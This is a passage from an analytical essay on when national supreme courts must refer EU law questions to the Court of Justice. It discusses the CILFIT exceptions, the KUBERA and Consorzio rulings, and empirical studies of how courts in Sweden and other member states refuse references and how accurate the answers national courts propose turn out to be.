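Only in the last row must the national court ask the Court of Justice. In the two rows above it, the court has to think harder but may still decline to ask. It is also unclear how much of the strict duty in the last row survives *Consorzio*. There, the Court of Justice asked only for vigilance when judges learn of diverging case law, within or between member states, which is close to the situation in which it had earlier found that duty. A cautious supreme court would treat the Portuguese case as still binding, but one that prefers to decide alone could quote *Consorzio* and say that it had been vigilant.

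Disagreement between the first-instance court and the appeal court in a single dispute is weak evidence of doubt, because appeals exist to correct mistakes. That may be why the Court based its answer on conflicting lines of national case law, although it had been asked about contradictory decisions in the employees' own case.

### Stopping the case before the question comes up

A supreme court can also leave a question of EU law unanswered by refusing to hear the case, without declaring the answer obvious. In many countries, the losing party must ask permission to appeal to the highest court, which then selects the cases it considers worth hearing.

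The Court of Justice's *KUBERA* judgment of 15 October 2024 arose from a dispute over 87,600 cans of Red Bull that KUBERA, a Slovenian food and drink trader, had bought in Türkiye and shipped to the port of Koper. Customs detained the cans while Red Bull went to court to protect its intellectual property rights. The cans had been made in Austria, and KUBERA argued that the EU regulation on detaining suspect goods does not apply to goods made by the owner of the rights. The Administrative Court ruled against it. KUBERA then asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal and, if the judges disagreed with its reading of the regulation, to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

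Three Slovenian judges decide on such an application. They grant leave if the case raises a legal question that matters for legal certainty or for the uniform application or development of the law. The statute gives examples, such as a lower court's departure from the Supreme Court's case law, but none mentions EU law. If the judges refuse, the statute requires them to say only that the conditions are not met, and nobody can appeal.

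The Supreme Court thought that KUBERA's applications failed this test, and it understood Slovenian law as not requiring it to consider a reference at this stage. The Slovenian Constitutional Court had taken a different view in March 2022, so the Supreme Court put the question to the Court of Justice. It had serious objections to the Constitutional Court's position. It argued that the three judges would have to examine the substance of an appeal they had not yet admitted to decide whether a reference was necessary. It also argued that an answer from the Court of Justice would have no practical effect at that point, because only a full examination of the appeal could establish whether EU law applied.

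The Court of Justice let the filter stand but required the Supreme Court to consider its duty to refer before refusing leave. Otherwise the lower court's reading of EU law could become the accepted one in Slovenia, even if the question should have been referred. The Supreme Court must check whether the question matters to the dispute and, if it does, whether one of the *CILFIT* exceptions applies. If a reference is necessary, the judges may refer the question at once and suspend the application for leave, or do so at a later stage. The Court thought the Slovenian judges could meet this requirement without new legislation by treating a question of EU law that calls for a reference as one that matters for the uniform application of the law.

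EU Law Live's *Consorzio Italian Management Reloaded* extends this conclusion to similar filters in other countries. A more critical case note, *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral under Article 267(3)*, warns that applying the duty rigorously would threaten effective decision-making in the highest national courts. The Court answered this concern by saying that the check requires no closer examination than Slovenian law already demands, since applicants must set out their legal question precisely and show why it is important. This is convincing for irrelevance, which the judges can often see from the application. It is less convincing for acte clair, because deciding that a question is unimportant takes much less work than becoming convinced that every other last-instance court in the EU would find the answer obvious.

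Even so, *KUBERA* leaves the decision with the supreme court. The three judges must now consider the question, but they may still conclude that the regulation is perfectly clear and refuse leave, provided they say which exception they rely on.

In *Aquino* (2017), a Belgian case, the Court of Justice accepted that a court of last instance still need not refer a question if it has to dismiss the appeal on procedural grounds. The national rule there made a ground of appeal inadmissible if it attacked only one of the reasons for a judgment and the remaining reasons were enough to support it. This is close to the exception for irrelevant questions, because the court does not need the answer if the appeal fails whatever EU law means.

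As in *Consorzio*, such a rule must neither disadvantage EU claims nor make EU rights too difficult to use. A court judges the difficulty by looking at the purpose of the rule within the proceedings as a whole, including the rights of the defence and legal certainty. The national court is again the first to make this assessment, which concerns its own position.

The Slovenian filter did not qualify for this exception because it is not purely procedural. In *Aquino* the national rule prevented the judges from examining the substance of the appeal, whereas the Slovenian judges have to weigh the importance of the legal question, including the part that concerns EU law. If an applicant in KUBERA's position missed the 30-day deadline, *Aquino* would presumably apply, and the Supreme Court could reject the application without considering whether to refer a question to the Court of Justice.

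### Equal partners, or judges in their own cause

Bobić (2025) describes *KUBERA* as a case about how much control the Court of Justice should have over supreme courts. These courts are arguably its most important intermediaries, since they apply EU law themselves and keep the rest of the national judiciary consistent. The Court therefore has a strong interest in empowering them, and on this account the *CILFIT* exceptions were one way of doing so.

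One argument for trusting national courts is that the procedure's designers conceived it as cooperation among equals, and a supreme court that must justify to Luxembourg every decision not to refer a question is no longer an equal. Bobek concedes that the relationship has become more hierarchical, but he thinks that national judges have also matured. They know EU law far better than they did in 1982, and supreme courts in particular are used to spotting questions that matter beyond a single case. He warns against designing the rules around a few reluctant courts when most comply. In Maastricht University's *The "Acte Clair Doctrine"*, Anne Pieter van der Mei, a professor of European social law, grants that it makes little sense to delay a case for an answer everyone can foresee.

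The old principle that nobody should be the judge of their own cause counts against this. It does not fit perfectly, because supreme court judges gain no money by declining to refer, but the case does end sooner and their own reading of the law prevails. The French Council of State had used acte clair to limit its duty in this way long before *CILFIT*. Even a court with no such motive can be sincerely wrong, and trusting its good faith does not protect against that. Van der Mei, writing before the Court had decided *X and van Dijk*, considered it risky to let courts decline whenever they are convinced "in their minds". The EU has many more member states than in 1982, so many more last-instance courts could each be convinced of something different.

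Bobek defends trusting national courts on the grounds that supreme courts ignore the letter of *CILFIT*, and the system has not collapsed under the many references that strict obedience would bring. He takes this as proof that they understand what the procedure is for. It is good evidence that they keep the Court's caseload bearable, but little evidence that they answered the unreferred questions correctly, because withholding a question reduces the caseload whether or not the court was right to withhold it.

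The alternatives to letting national courts judge for themselves also have problems. If the parties could compel a reference, anyone who benefits from delay could hold up a case for more than a year. If the Court of Justice decided which questions had obvious answers, it would first have to receive them all. The Court does filter some appeals from the General Court, which go ahead only if it finds that they raise an issue significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. That works because the losing party can bring the appeal to the Court directly. In the reference procedure only the national judge can send the question, so the first decision will probably stay with that judge, and most of the protection against mistakes has to come afterwards. Advocate General Wahl, who favoured trusting supreme courts, pointed to claims for damages against the state and to proceedings by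 the European Commission. Van der Mei doubted that either would help much, because damages are extremely difficult to obtain and the Commission is not eager to take member states to court over their judges' decisions.

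## How supreme courts apply the test in their judgments

In May 2019, the Court of Justice's research department surveyed judgments from all 28 countries that were then member states, including the United Kingdom, mainly to find out what national judges understand by "any reasonable doubt". It looked mostly at supreme court judgments, along with some decisions of lower courts ruling at last instance and of constitutional courts reviewing another court's decision not to refer a question. The survey describes the courts' practices and gives a rough idea of how common they are, but no percentages.

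The department found no member state whose courts systematically work through all, or even some, of the *CILFIT* conditions before calling an answer obvious. It added that judges often examine the conditions that support the conclusion they intend to reach. This is worse than skipping a few conditions for lack of time, because a judge who checks only the conditions that favour a chosen answer is unlikely to find a reason for doubt.

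### Which conditions judges actually use

According to the department, judges sometimes copy the central condition into their reasons, stating that other courts would find the answer equally obvious, but they usually do not say how they met it. The UK Supreme Court was an exception. In one case it accepted that a court could decide without a reference if it had examined every opposing argument in depth and concluded that no court elsewhere could accept any of them "on any conventional basis of reasoning". In another, it inferred that the answer was equally obvious abroad because the question concerned only EU law. The second argument is much weaker, because many questions that concern only EU law have divided courts across Europe.

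Reading foreign judgments is a more direct way to find out what foreign judges think, but courts in only a few countries do so. Supreme courts in the Czech Republic, Ireland, Spain and Austria have cited foreign case law to help show that there was no doubt. The House of Lords, the UK's highest court until 2009, once declined to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice even though courts in other member states had ruled the other way.

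The courts describe their own practice similarly. ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, sent its members a questionnaire for a seminar in Stockholm. Its report, *Preliminary rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2023), summarises the answers from 28 countries. All 28 courts said that they apply the *CILFIT* criteria, but most said that they do not normally examine how other countries interpret a provision when they assess whether it is acte clair. The Estonian, Latvian, Dutch and Slovak courts sometimes ask their colleagues through the association's forum, and the Slovenian court commonly looks at the case law of some other supreme courts when it can access it. A court that makes no such inquiries has to judge what other courts would think from its own reading alone.

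Courts are also inconsistent in comparing language versions. The Court of Justice's researchers found examples in 11 of the 28 countries, and even there judges did not compare versions routinely. When they did, they usually looked at a few, most often the English, French and German. Only one court, the Court of Appeal in Katowice in Poland, said it had considered every version. None of the decisions the researchers consulted dealt directly with the warning that EU law has its own terminology.

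Judges consider context and purpose somewhat more often than the test's other conditions. In several countries they cite the aim of a directive, its neighbouring provisions, a Commission report or an earlier version of the text, though not routinely. They would use the same methods on any national statute. They mostly leave out the conditions that require them to look beyond their own language, legal vocabulary and country. Those conditions are also the most likely to reveal a mistake that a judge can't see from within a single legal system.

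Courts also differ on how much doubt calls for a reference. The House of Lords and later the UK Supreme Court asked whether a reading was "clear beyond the bounds of reasonable argument". The Court of Appeal in Lisbon thought it could decide alone if any lawyer, "even an ill-informed one", would choose the same solution. The French Court of Cassation has refused references because a question raised no "serious difficulty". This probably tolerates more doubt than *CILFIT* does, since a doubt can be reasonable without being serious. Some courts, including the Polish Supreme Administrative Court, sometimes omit "reasonable" and refer to "any doubt", which, taken literally, is stricter than the Court of Justice requires. The researchers warned against reading too much into these phrases, because courts use them inconsistently and seldom explain how they apply them.

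Judges disagree about whether an answer can be obvious if it takes extensive reasoning to reach. In the House of Lords' view, a provision that needed such reasoning was not acte clair. The Austrian Administrative Court has held several times that having to resolve complex points of law does not in itself oblige it to refer. The Austrian view fits better with the conditions in *CILFIT*, which require considerable work before a court may call anything obvious, but the British view is easier for an outsider to apply, because anyone can see how many pages a court needed.

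National constitutional courts differ on how strictly judges must apply the conditions. The Czech Constitutional Court found that the country's Supreme Court had not compared language versions and had ignored the special features of EU terminology and interpretation, but it excused these omissions on the ground that the conditions are not absolute. The Slovenian Constitutional Court held that ordinary courts must apply all the conditions, but the Slovenian Supreme Court does not appear to do so often.

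### Considerations that courts add themselves

Besides using the official conditions selectively, courts consider factors that *CILFIT* does not mention, some of which are sensible evidence of whether there is doubt. Courts in the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria have justified a duty to refer by citing disagreement among legal scholars about a provision. The Latvian Constitutional Court has relied on expert witnesses who found the rules clear.

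Disagreement among a supreme court's own judges should be even stronger evidence of doubt. If they split over what a provision means, it is hard to see how the majority can be convinced that every other last-instance court would find its answer obvious. The highest courts in Greece and the United Kingdom have usually treated a lack of unanimity as a reason to refer. But the researchers found more courts that declined to refer despite a split, including supreme courts in the Czech Republic, Estonia, Spain, Cyprus and Sweden.

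The majority's position in such a case has some merit, because a dissent may rest on an implausible reading, which creates no reasonable doubt under *Consorzio*. But the dissenter is an experienced judge who has read the same file and heard the same arguments, and so is a better guide to what judges elsewhere might think than anything the majority could imagine. Outsiders can also check a published dissent. Broberg and Fenger (2011) aimed to make the doctrine more workable in this way by identifying situations that rule out acte clair, including some in which opinions diverge, and then examining how far national courts respect the case law.

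Other additions are harder to defend. In some decisions, Portuguese courts treat the brevity of an EU rule as relevant, apparently because they assume a short rule is clearer. Short rules are often less clear, as the series of references about the two words "extraordinary circumstances" shows.

The Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court has found a directive clear in the light of the Bulgarian legislation that implements it. This is backwards, because national legislation has to follow the directive. If parliament misread the directive, a court that uses the legislation as its guide will repeat the mistake without noticing.

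Courts in the Czech Republic, Ireland, Hungary, Malta and the United Kingdom have also cited the need to avoid delay as a reason not to refer a question, though usually only as an extra argument. Courts in the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Luxembourg have said they did not want to overburden the Court of Justice. Both concerns are understandable, but they do not affect whether the answer is obvious.

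In one case the UK Supreme Court decided an issue that was already pending in Luxembourg without waiting for the answer, saying that the dispute needed a quick end. The judges openly acknowledged that they did not consider the provision acte clair. *X and van Dijk* does not cover such a case, because it lets a court go ahead only if it finds the answer obvious. Had the judges written that the provision was clear, nobody reading the judgment could have told this case from an ordinary acte clair.

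The researchers concluded that many last-instance courts make "generous use" of their discretion. They listed 15 countries where courts seemed either hesitant to refer or so liberal in reading the duty that they sometimes applied the criteria laxly. This is a serious criticism from the Court's own staff, but two things limit its weight. It relies in particular on legal commentators, who have more reason to write about a bad refusal than about a routine one. It also concerns the courts' reasoning, which can be poor even when they reach the right answer.

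### Is acte clair the main way out?

Acte clair attracts most of the controversy, but the researchers found that courts in many member states used the other two exceptions far more often. They had no figures, but some are now available for Sweden.

In *How Swedish Courts Give Reasons when Deciding not to Refer*, Nilsson (2026) collected 668 decisions from 2013 to 2021 in which Swedish courts at all levels explicitly declined to make a reference, mostly after a party had asked for one. He searched a database covering most Swedish judgments and merged near-identical cases, since one appeal court had decided 1,220 almost identical disputes about healthcare costs in 2020 alone. He read each judgment in full, because judges often explain a refusal somewhere other than in the sentence that announces it, and excluded twelve decisions whose reasons he could not understand. In the remaining cases,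 courts of last instance gave 156 reasons, sometimes more than one per decision.

| Reason given at last instance | Number | Share | What the judges wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 62 | 40% | 55 said that the EU question did not matter to the outcome |
| Acte éclairé | 49 | 31% | 12 named the earlier Court of Justice ruling, 33 left the reader to find it elsewhere in the judgment, and 4 pointed to none |
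| Acte clair | 17 | 11% | 2 showed a comparison of language versions |
| Other | 28 | 18% | 19 said in some form that no question had arisen and that there was no doubt or no need to ask |

Acte clair was therefore the least used of the three exceptions, and Swedish last-instance courts seldom relied on it alone. Irrelevance and acte éclairé together made up 71% of the reasons. If the Swedish figures are at all typical, making acte clair much stricter would not affect most stated refusals.

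This is reassuring only to the extent that the other two exceptions can be trusted. Petrić thinks they "were never really a problem". Nilsson, who is more cautious, accepts that irrelevance is a fully legitimate ground for not referring and that parties may ask for many references their cases do not need. But he also considers it an easy way for courts to evade the duty to refer. He cites a 1966 warning that courts could "circuminterpret" European law, or interpret their way around it and decide the case on national law.

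Marcisz (2024), in *Comment to the Judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court*, argues that it is a mistake to treat irrelevance as a separate exception, because whether an EU rule covers a case is itself a question of EU law. In the Slovenian dispute over cans of Red Bull, for example, if the Supreme Court had said that EU law was irrelevant because the regulation on suspect goods did not apply to goods made by the owner of the rights, it would have answered the question KUBERA wanted it to refer. In such a case the court needs acte clair or acte éclairé, whatever it calls its reason.

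This goes too far for the ordinary case, in which a claim fails on the facts or on a point of national law and the court no longer needs to answer the EU question. The Swedish figures suggest that such cases are much more common. Of the 62 times Swedish courts refused to refer a question because it was irrelevant, they said 55 times that it did not affect the outcome and only once that EU law did not apply. In some of those 55 cases, the court may have decided the scope of an EU rule without saying so, and Nilsson did not check whether courts had used the exceptions correctly.

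Courts also do not always distinguish acte éclairé from acte clair. The Swedish Supreme Court often says that EU law "is clear or has been clarified", which covers both exceptions without choosing between them. The Court of Justice's researchers found the same practice in a dozen countries, where judges cite an existing ruling as one reason for thinking that a provision is clear. Earlier rulings rarely match a new case exactly, so a court often has to extend a ruling to a somewhat different situation. It must then judge whether the extension is obviously right, even if it describes the point as settled. Some of the 49 Swedish refusals for acte éclairé could be of this kind. The 12 that named the ruling are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare the two cases.

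The Swedish data also hardly cover refusals of leave to appeal, which is a larger gap. The database does not index those decisions by whether a party asked for a reference, and there are signs that judges explain them less thoroughly. Of the 28 courts that answered ACA-Europe, 18 have leave requirements or similar filters. The Estonian court said that it usually refuses leave with almost no reasoning. A supreme court that turns a case away at this stage may never mention any of the three exceptions, so for some courts the filter could be a more important way to avoid a reference than all three. Nilsson's numbers also leave out courts that settled a question of EU law without mentioning a reference.

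When Swedish courts explained a refusal, they mostly relied on irrelevance or acte éclairé, and the same is probably true in many other countries. Acte clair is rarer, but it leaves an outsider with less to check. When Swedish judges invoke it, they seldom show any of the steps that *CILFIT* requires, and 15 of the 17 refusals gave no sign that anyone had looked at a second language.

Swedish last-instance courts, which a national law has required to give reasons since 2006, explain more than the courts below them. Of the reasons they gave, 18% fell outside the recognised grounds, compared with 58% in other courts, which most often said that they found "no reason to refer". That wording is uninformative, but it isn't a breach, because lower courts are free to decline. Four refusals at last instance used the same wording, and Nilsson thinks that these fell short of what the law requires.

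### How much a one-line refusal reveals

Marcisz examined a refusal to refer that gave particularly little reasoning. On 16 February 2023, some 16 months after *Consorzio*, the Supreme Administrative Court in Warsaw dismissed a Polish company's appeal over how customs had classified its goods. The judges considered a reference but decided against it because neither they nor the court below had any doubt about the EU rules. They did not explain why they had no doubt, and they cited four of their own judgments but none from the Court of Justice.

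The judges in 2023 also wrote, wrongly, that a court of last resort is as free as a lower court to decide whether to refer. Marcisz found the same claim in one of the four earlier judgments, from 2013, where the judges attributed it to the Court of Justice without citing a case. He says that no such case exists. Another of the four, from January 2017, had distinguished clearly between the two kinds of court, but the judges in 2023 repeated the error. The duty to refer is meant to prevent national case law from departing from EU law in this way.

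The customs case does not seem to be unusual. The court's database contains 116 decisions that mention acte clair. When Marcisz looked, the four most recent all defined it as an answer so obvious that no reasonable doubt remains, but none explained how a judge should tell. He describes the method in the customs case and these four earlier decisions as "pure impression". Searching for the term probably undercounts how often the court uses the exception, since the judges in the customs case applied it without naming it.

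Marcisz nevertheless excuses the court for ignoring the *CILFIT* criteria, although he considers it a breach of EU law, because he thinks, like several Advocates General, that the criteria are unworkable. He even understands why the judges did not cite *CILFIT*, since they could only have cited it to reject it. But he criticises them for giving no explanation. He thinks a court that claims to have no doubt should set out its interpretation and show that uncontroversial methods lead to it. A court could do this in a paragraph or two.

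When a judgment doesn't mention the *CILFIT* criteria, readers can't tell whether the judges applied them. The Court of Justice's own researchers cautioned that courts may use the criteria without mentioning them. Supreme courts also do a lot of preparation that doesn't appear in their judgments. A judge at the Czech Supreme Administrative Court can ask the court's documentation department for an analysis of the EU law in a case. The French Council of State has an internal guide for its judges on when the criteria call for a reference.

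Estonia shows how far a court's published reasons may differ from its practice. Its Supreme Court told ACA-Europe that its analysis always includes other language versions, because its judges had several times found that the Estonian text differed substantially from the English, French or German. It also said that its reasons often refer to those versions when it relies on acte clair. Researchers who read its judgments in 2019 had found that it sometimes examined them. If the court's account is accurate, its judgments show only part of the comparison it makes. Its practice may also have changed in the four years between the two surveys, or the court may have slightly overstated how often it compares versions. The questionnaire can't settle this, because the courts were reporting on themselves and knew what the right answer was.

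A short refusal may also be a fair response to a poor request. Nilsson notes that some parties ask for a reference vaguely, without formulating a question or arguing why an answer is necessary. The Czech court told ACA-Europe that it gives fuller reasons when a party has argued the point in detail. Lack of time is another possible explanation. But the quality of the request cannot justify every short refusal, because some well-argued requests in the Swedish data also received a single uninformative sentence.

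A full explanation doesn't prove that the court made a careful assessment, either. If judges tend to pick the conditions that suit their conclusion, as the research department observed, a judgment that cites two foreign language versions and the purpose of the directive may still leave out a third version that pointed the other way. But a written explanation gives the losing party, a law professor or a judge in another country something specific to dispute, because they can look at the versions the court cited and the ones it left out. The company in the customs case had nothing specific to dispute, because the court said only that the judges had no doubt.

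## How many questions are withheld, and how often courts are wrong

Nobody has directly measured how many questions of EU law supreme courts decide without asking the Court of Justice, or how often their answers are wrong. The courts' written reasons show only how judges justify not referring a question. Researchers have instead used Swedish court records, counts of references, interviews with judges, and the answers that national courts suggest when they refer a question.

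### Why nobody has a direct count

Calculating how often courts overuse acte clair would require a list of all the questions they settled alone and a reliable verdict on each. No such list exists, because a judgment that decides a point of EU law without mentioning a reference looks like any other. If neither the judges nor the parties noticed the point, the judgment may not mention EU law at all. To compile the list, a researcher would have to reread all of a court's judgments and work out which cases depended on an unsettled point.

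Rulings on the withheld questions are also missing, because the Court of Justice answers only questions that reach it. It may decide the same point years later in a case from another country, which shows whether the earlier national judgment was right. But it rarely has occasion to say whether the answer was obvious when the national court ruled. It did so in *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* only because the employees had sued the Portuguese state.

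A court overuses acte clair whenever it relies on the exception despite reasonable doubt, whether or not its answer is right. Even a complete list of wrong answers would therefore miss some overuses. Wrong answers without overuse should be very rare, because the Court of Justice will hardly ever disagree with an answer that really was beyond reasonable doubt. So the number of wrong answers is roughly a minimum for the number of overuses.

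### What Swedish judgments record

Nilsson (2026), in *The Questions That Never Came*, came closest to counting courts' decisions on whether to refer. He combined the 668 refusals from his study of stated reasons with the 60 cases from the same years in which Swedish courts made a reference. Courts had explicitly decided whether to refer in these 728 cases, among about 1.5 million judgments, and had referred in 8% of the 728.

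Nilsson found an explicit decision in only about one judgment in 2,000. That ratio is somewhat too low, because he merged near-identical disputes among the 728 cases but not among the 1.5 million. His search would also have missed decisions that a court took before its judgment and didn't mention in it. He asked judges at 22 courts about this, and their answers suggested that courts leave very few decisions out of the judgment.

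The parties raised the matter in 92% of the 728 cases, and judges turned down about 95% of their requests. Courts of last instance, which must refer, made a reference in response to 14% of the requests (22 in all), while lower courts, which may refer, did so for fewer than 2%. Courts of last instance made 39 of the 60 references, although lower courts handle far more cases. After Nilsson controlled for the type of court and the other party's attitude, the odds of a reference were about eleven times higher at last instance. He thinks the duty to refer explains part of this difference, but warns that courts of last instance can refer more often than lower courts and still not refer every time they should.

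Judges began 25 of the 60 references without a request from any party, and 16 of those 25 came from courts of last instance. In 12 of the cases where judges raised the possibility of a reference, at least one party objected, and the court still referred 11 of them. These judges were plainly not avoiding the Court of Justice. Nilsson recorded 36 cases in which judges raised the possibility, so they referred 69% of them, but this percentage is less informative than it looks because it leaves out judges who silently considered a reference and dropped the idea.

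A success rate of 14% means that courts of last instance refused about 135 requests. Many requests don't deserve a reference, so this figure doesn't measure how often they were wrong to refuse. The most common reason these courts gave for refusing was irrelevance. Across all courts, 85 requests were conditional, meaning that the party wanted a reference only if it would otherwise lose or if the judges did not share its reading of the law. One of the 85 led to a reference, perhaps partly because courts decided such cases on other grounds. Of the unconditional requests, courts granted about half of those that the other party supported or expressly did not oppose, 9% of those it opposed, and 1% of those it ignored. Nilsson suggests that many of the ignored requests may have been too weak to be worth answering.

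Occasionally an outsider has some reason to question a refusal. In a case about a Swedish school law, the Migration Court of Appeal itself raised the possibility of a reference, then declined because it considered the point already settled by the EU Court of Justice. The Migration Court in Gothenburg, a lower court, had already referred a similar case. The two courts apparently disagreed about how settled the law was. But the lower court was free to ask even about a settled point, so its reference doesn't prove that the higher court breached its duty to refer.

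Like Nilsson's data on stated reasons, the 14% success rate leaves out nearly all refusals of leave to appeal. Every request for a reference in those cases failed, so the true success rate at last instance must be below 14%. Nobody knows how many such requests there were, but if there were 300, the rate would be about 5%.

Questions that nobody raised are also missing. Nilsson cites earlier research by Mattias Derlén and Johan Lindholm, who found that for each case Swedish lower courts referred, they decided at least 1,200 by applying existing rulings of the Court of Justice. Most of those cases probably needed no reference, since national courts are supposed to apply existing rulings. But if even one in a hundred involved a doubtful extension of a ruling, lower courts left about twelve questions unasked for every one they asked. Lower courts are allowed to decide such questions alone, but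 supreme courts also apply existing rulings, and no comparable figure exists for them.

### Are there too few references?

Critics of national courts have often relied on a simpler measure, the number of references a country sends. Sweden has long had a reputation for sending few. Nilsson's study of stated reasons recounts that in 2004 the European Commission complained that the Swedish Supreme Court had made only two references by the end of 2001, seven years after Sweden joined the EU. Bernitz's report on how Swedish courts use the procedure, *Förhandsavgöranden av EU-domstolen*, concluded that they were overly cautious. The milder English summary from its publisher, the Swedish European policy research institute SIEPS (2010), describes the courts as more open than in the first years of membership but still somewhat cautious, with remarkably few references in environmental, social and immigration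 law. Wallerman Ghavanini's *Judicial dialogue à la Nordique* (2025) still finds Nordic courts predominantly passive towards the procedure.

Broberg and Fenger disputed Sweden's reputation in 2015. According to Nilsson's summary, they argued that Swedish courts refer about as many questions as one would expect given the country's population, inclination to litigate and length of EU membership.

Whether a country's courts seem reluctant to refer questions depends on which country they are compared with. Swedish courts made about seven references a year between 2013 and 2021. Irish courts made 45 in the six years from 2013 to 2018 (Krommendijk 2020, *Irish Courts and the European Court of Justice*), slightly more per year in a country with about half as many people. French courts, in a country with more than six times Sweden's population, made 17 in 2025. Relative to population, Swedish courts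 therefore appear to refer less often than Irish courts but more often than French ones, and adjusting for the amount of litigation could change the ranking again.

Broberg and Fenger's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers reluctance from Sweden's raw total. But it can't show that Swedish courts comply with the duty to refer, because the expected number is based on the behaviour of other countries' courts, which may also withhold questions they have a duty to refer.

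A court may also refer few questions because its judges know EU law well. The Irish Supreme Court made nine references in the 1990s and six in the 2000s, when three former members of the Court of Justice sat on it. Two people told Krommendijk that these judges knew the answers to questions of EU law and were quicker to consider a matter acte clair. The judges may well have been right to do so, but the fall from nine to six is equally consistent with overconfidence.

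Across the EU, there is little sign that supreme courts avoid the Court of Justice. Dyevre and Glavina of KU Leuven classified every reference from 1961 to 2017 by the level of the court that sent it. Courts of first instance sent the most for about four decades. Supreme courts overtook them around 2000 and have consistently sent as many or more since the mid-2000s, although the EU had only 65 supreme courts and several thousand courts of first instance. *Who refers most?*, the longer study behind these figures, found that appeal courts had also overtaken courts of first instance. In the Netherlands, the three supreme courts sent nearly 55% of all references.

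Krommendijk (2019), in *Why do lower courts refer in the absence of a legal obligation?*, says that most references come from lower courts, and the Court of Justice's annual tables also suggest this. Supreme courts can still send more references than courts of first instance, because lower courts also include appeal courts.

This is a remarkable number of references for a group of 65 courts, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that acte clair has made the duty to refer meaningless. But it is weak evidence about how often these courts overuse the exception. Supreme courts deal mainly with difficult points of law, so they have more occasions to refer than other courts do. They could refer hundreds of questions and still withhold others they should have sent.

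### How often the Court of Justice agrees

To find out whether national courts get the law right, we need cases in which a national court wrote down its own answer before the Court of Justice gave one, not just counts of references. Some references include such an answer, because the Court invites national judges to say briefly how they would answer their own questions. The Court's website has published the full requests since mid-2018.

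Petrić (2024), in *National Courts Proposing Answers to the Questions Referred for Preliminary Ruling*, read all 720 requests that the Court received between July 2018 and the end of 2019. The national judges gave some indication of their view in 263 of them, and in 99 they proposed a clear answer and argued for it. These 99 requests came from courts in 21 member states and contained 132 questions, on subjects from customs duties to asylum. Petrić compared the proposed answers with the judgments that followed.

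The Court of Justice confirmed the proposed answer to 72 of the 132 questions (54.5%) and reached a different answer to the other 60. Courts of last instance did no better than lower courts: they were right on 33 of 61 questions (54.1%), compared with 39 of 71 (54.9%). With a sample of only 61, the underlying rate for last-instance courts could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 67%. But if they were much better than lower courts at predicting the Court's answers, some of that advantage should have shown up here.

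"Right" in this study means only that the Court of Justice later agreed. Lawyers may think some of the Court's rulings are mistaken, but agreement with it is a fair measure here because the duty to refer exists to stop national case law from diverging from its interpretation.

Success depended heavily on the kind of answer a court proposed. Petrić called an answer "pro-EU" if, for example, it widened the scope of EU law, made that law easier to enforce or gave national authorities less freedom, and "anti-EU" if it did the opposite. Neutral answers mostly concerned technical matters, such as the customs heading for a copper rod.

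| Answer proposed by the national court | Confirmed by the Court of Justice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-EU | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| Neutral | 17 of 51 | 33% |
| Anti-EU | 6 of 21 | 29% |

Petrić reads this as a sign that the Court of Justice leans towards European integration even in routine cases. His definitions may explain part of the pattern, because he counted support from the European Commission as one mark of a pro-EU answer, and the Commission's specialist lawyers may support an answer because it is legally sound. Even so, the score for neutral answers is strikingly low, below what random guessing would be expected to achieve on questions with two possible answers.

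A German case shows how an able court can go wrong. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate paid for school transport only for children who lived there, which excluded the children of people who worked in the state but lived across the border. The state's Higher Administrative Court identified the right regulation, principles and case law, and agreed with the Court of Justice on nearly every step. But it suggested that the rule did not discriminate indirectly against foreign workers, because more than 95% of the workers affected were German. The Court of Justice considered that figure irrelevant and found indirect discrimination. If the German judges had been sure of their answer and decided alone, their judgment would have looked thorough.

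In 91 of the 132 questions, the national judges used few or none of the arguments on which the Court of Justice later relied, and they were right on only 32 of those 91. When they used at least about half of those arguments, they were right on 40 of 41. Petrić connects this with the courts' different resources. The Court of Justice hears from the Commission and national governments and has its own research department, while a national court depends largely on the parties.

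The contrast exaggerates how much good arguments help, because two courts that reach opposite answers will cite different arguments. But it does point to a danger of deciding alone. An answer can seem obvious because nobody has presented the arguments against it, and a court that doesn't refer the question won't hear them from the Court of Justice.

### From referred questions to unreferred ones

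Petrić studied questions that judges had chosen to send, and the error rate of about 45% applies to the answers national courts proposed to those questions. The rate may be different when courts decide alone.

Judges mostly refer questions they find difficult. A supreme court that calls an answer obvious is usually deciding an easier question, so its error rate should be lower than the rate for answers proposed in requests, and for most refusals probably much lower. Judges who propose an answer in a request also know that the Court of Justice will check it, so they may offer a tentative view that they would have examined more closely before basing a final judgment on it.

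Other differences suggest that courts deciding alone may be wrong more often than those in the study. As Petrić notes, judges who refer tend to know EU law well, and those who also propose an answer are probably among the more confident, since fear of being contradicted deters others. Judges who never refer may know less. The proposed answers also favoured EU law far more often than they restricted it, by 60 to 21. If courts that decide alone side with national rules more often, their record could resemble the 29% success rate for anti-EU answers. Some judges also fail to refer because they have overlooked the difficulty, and a study of referred questions cannot include their mistakes.

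The first of these effects is probably the strongest, because acte clair is meant to separate easy questions from hard ones, and most supreme courts presumably do this with some success. Unreferred questions would be as risky as referred ones only if courts mistook a great many hard questions for easy ones. Petrić's figure is therefore better treated as a pessimistic assumption than as an estimate.

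Swedish courts of last instance gave acte clair as a reason 17 times between 2013 and 2021. Some of those 17 answers may really have been obvious, and therefore correct. If the courts got 46% of the others wrong, the error rate for last-instance courts in Petrić's sample, the number of mistakes depends almost entirely on how many answers were obvious.

| Assumption about the 17 answers | Overuses | Wrong answers |
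|---|---|---|
| All were obvious | 0 | 0 |
| Four in five were obvious | About 3 | About 2 |
| Half were obvious | 8 or 9 | About 4 |
| None was obvious | 17 | About 8 |
| None was obvious, and all restricted EU law | 17 | About 12 |

The last row uses the 71% error rate for anti-EU answers. The last two rows are hard to believe, since they would be true only if Swedish supreme courts never once recognised an easy question. The first row requires that they never made a mistake. Between zero and four wrong answers seems the most reasonable guess, but the guess rests on a judgment about how well supreme courts sort their questions, and there are no data on that. Even if each answer had exactly a 46% risk of being wrong, chance alone could easily produce as few as four mistakes or as many as twelve in 17 cases.

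The two sets of cases may also not match. Only two of Petrić's 99 requests came from Sweden, while 38 came from Germany. Nilsson found that Swedish last-instance courts relied on acte clair alone, without comparing language versions, in only nine cases. Most of the others also cited existing rulings of the Court of Justice, which should have made a mistake less likely. Counting only the nine would roughly halve every figure in the table.

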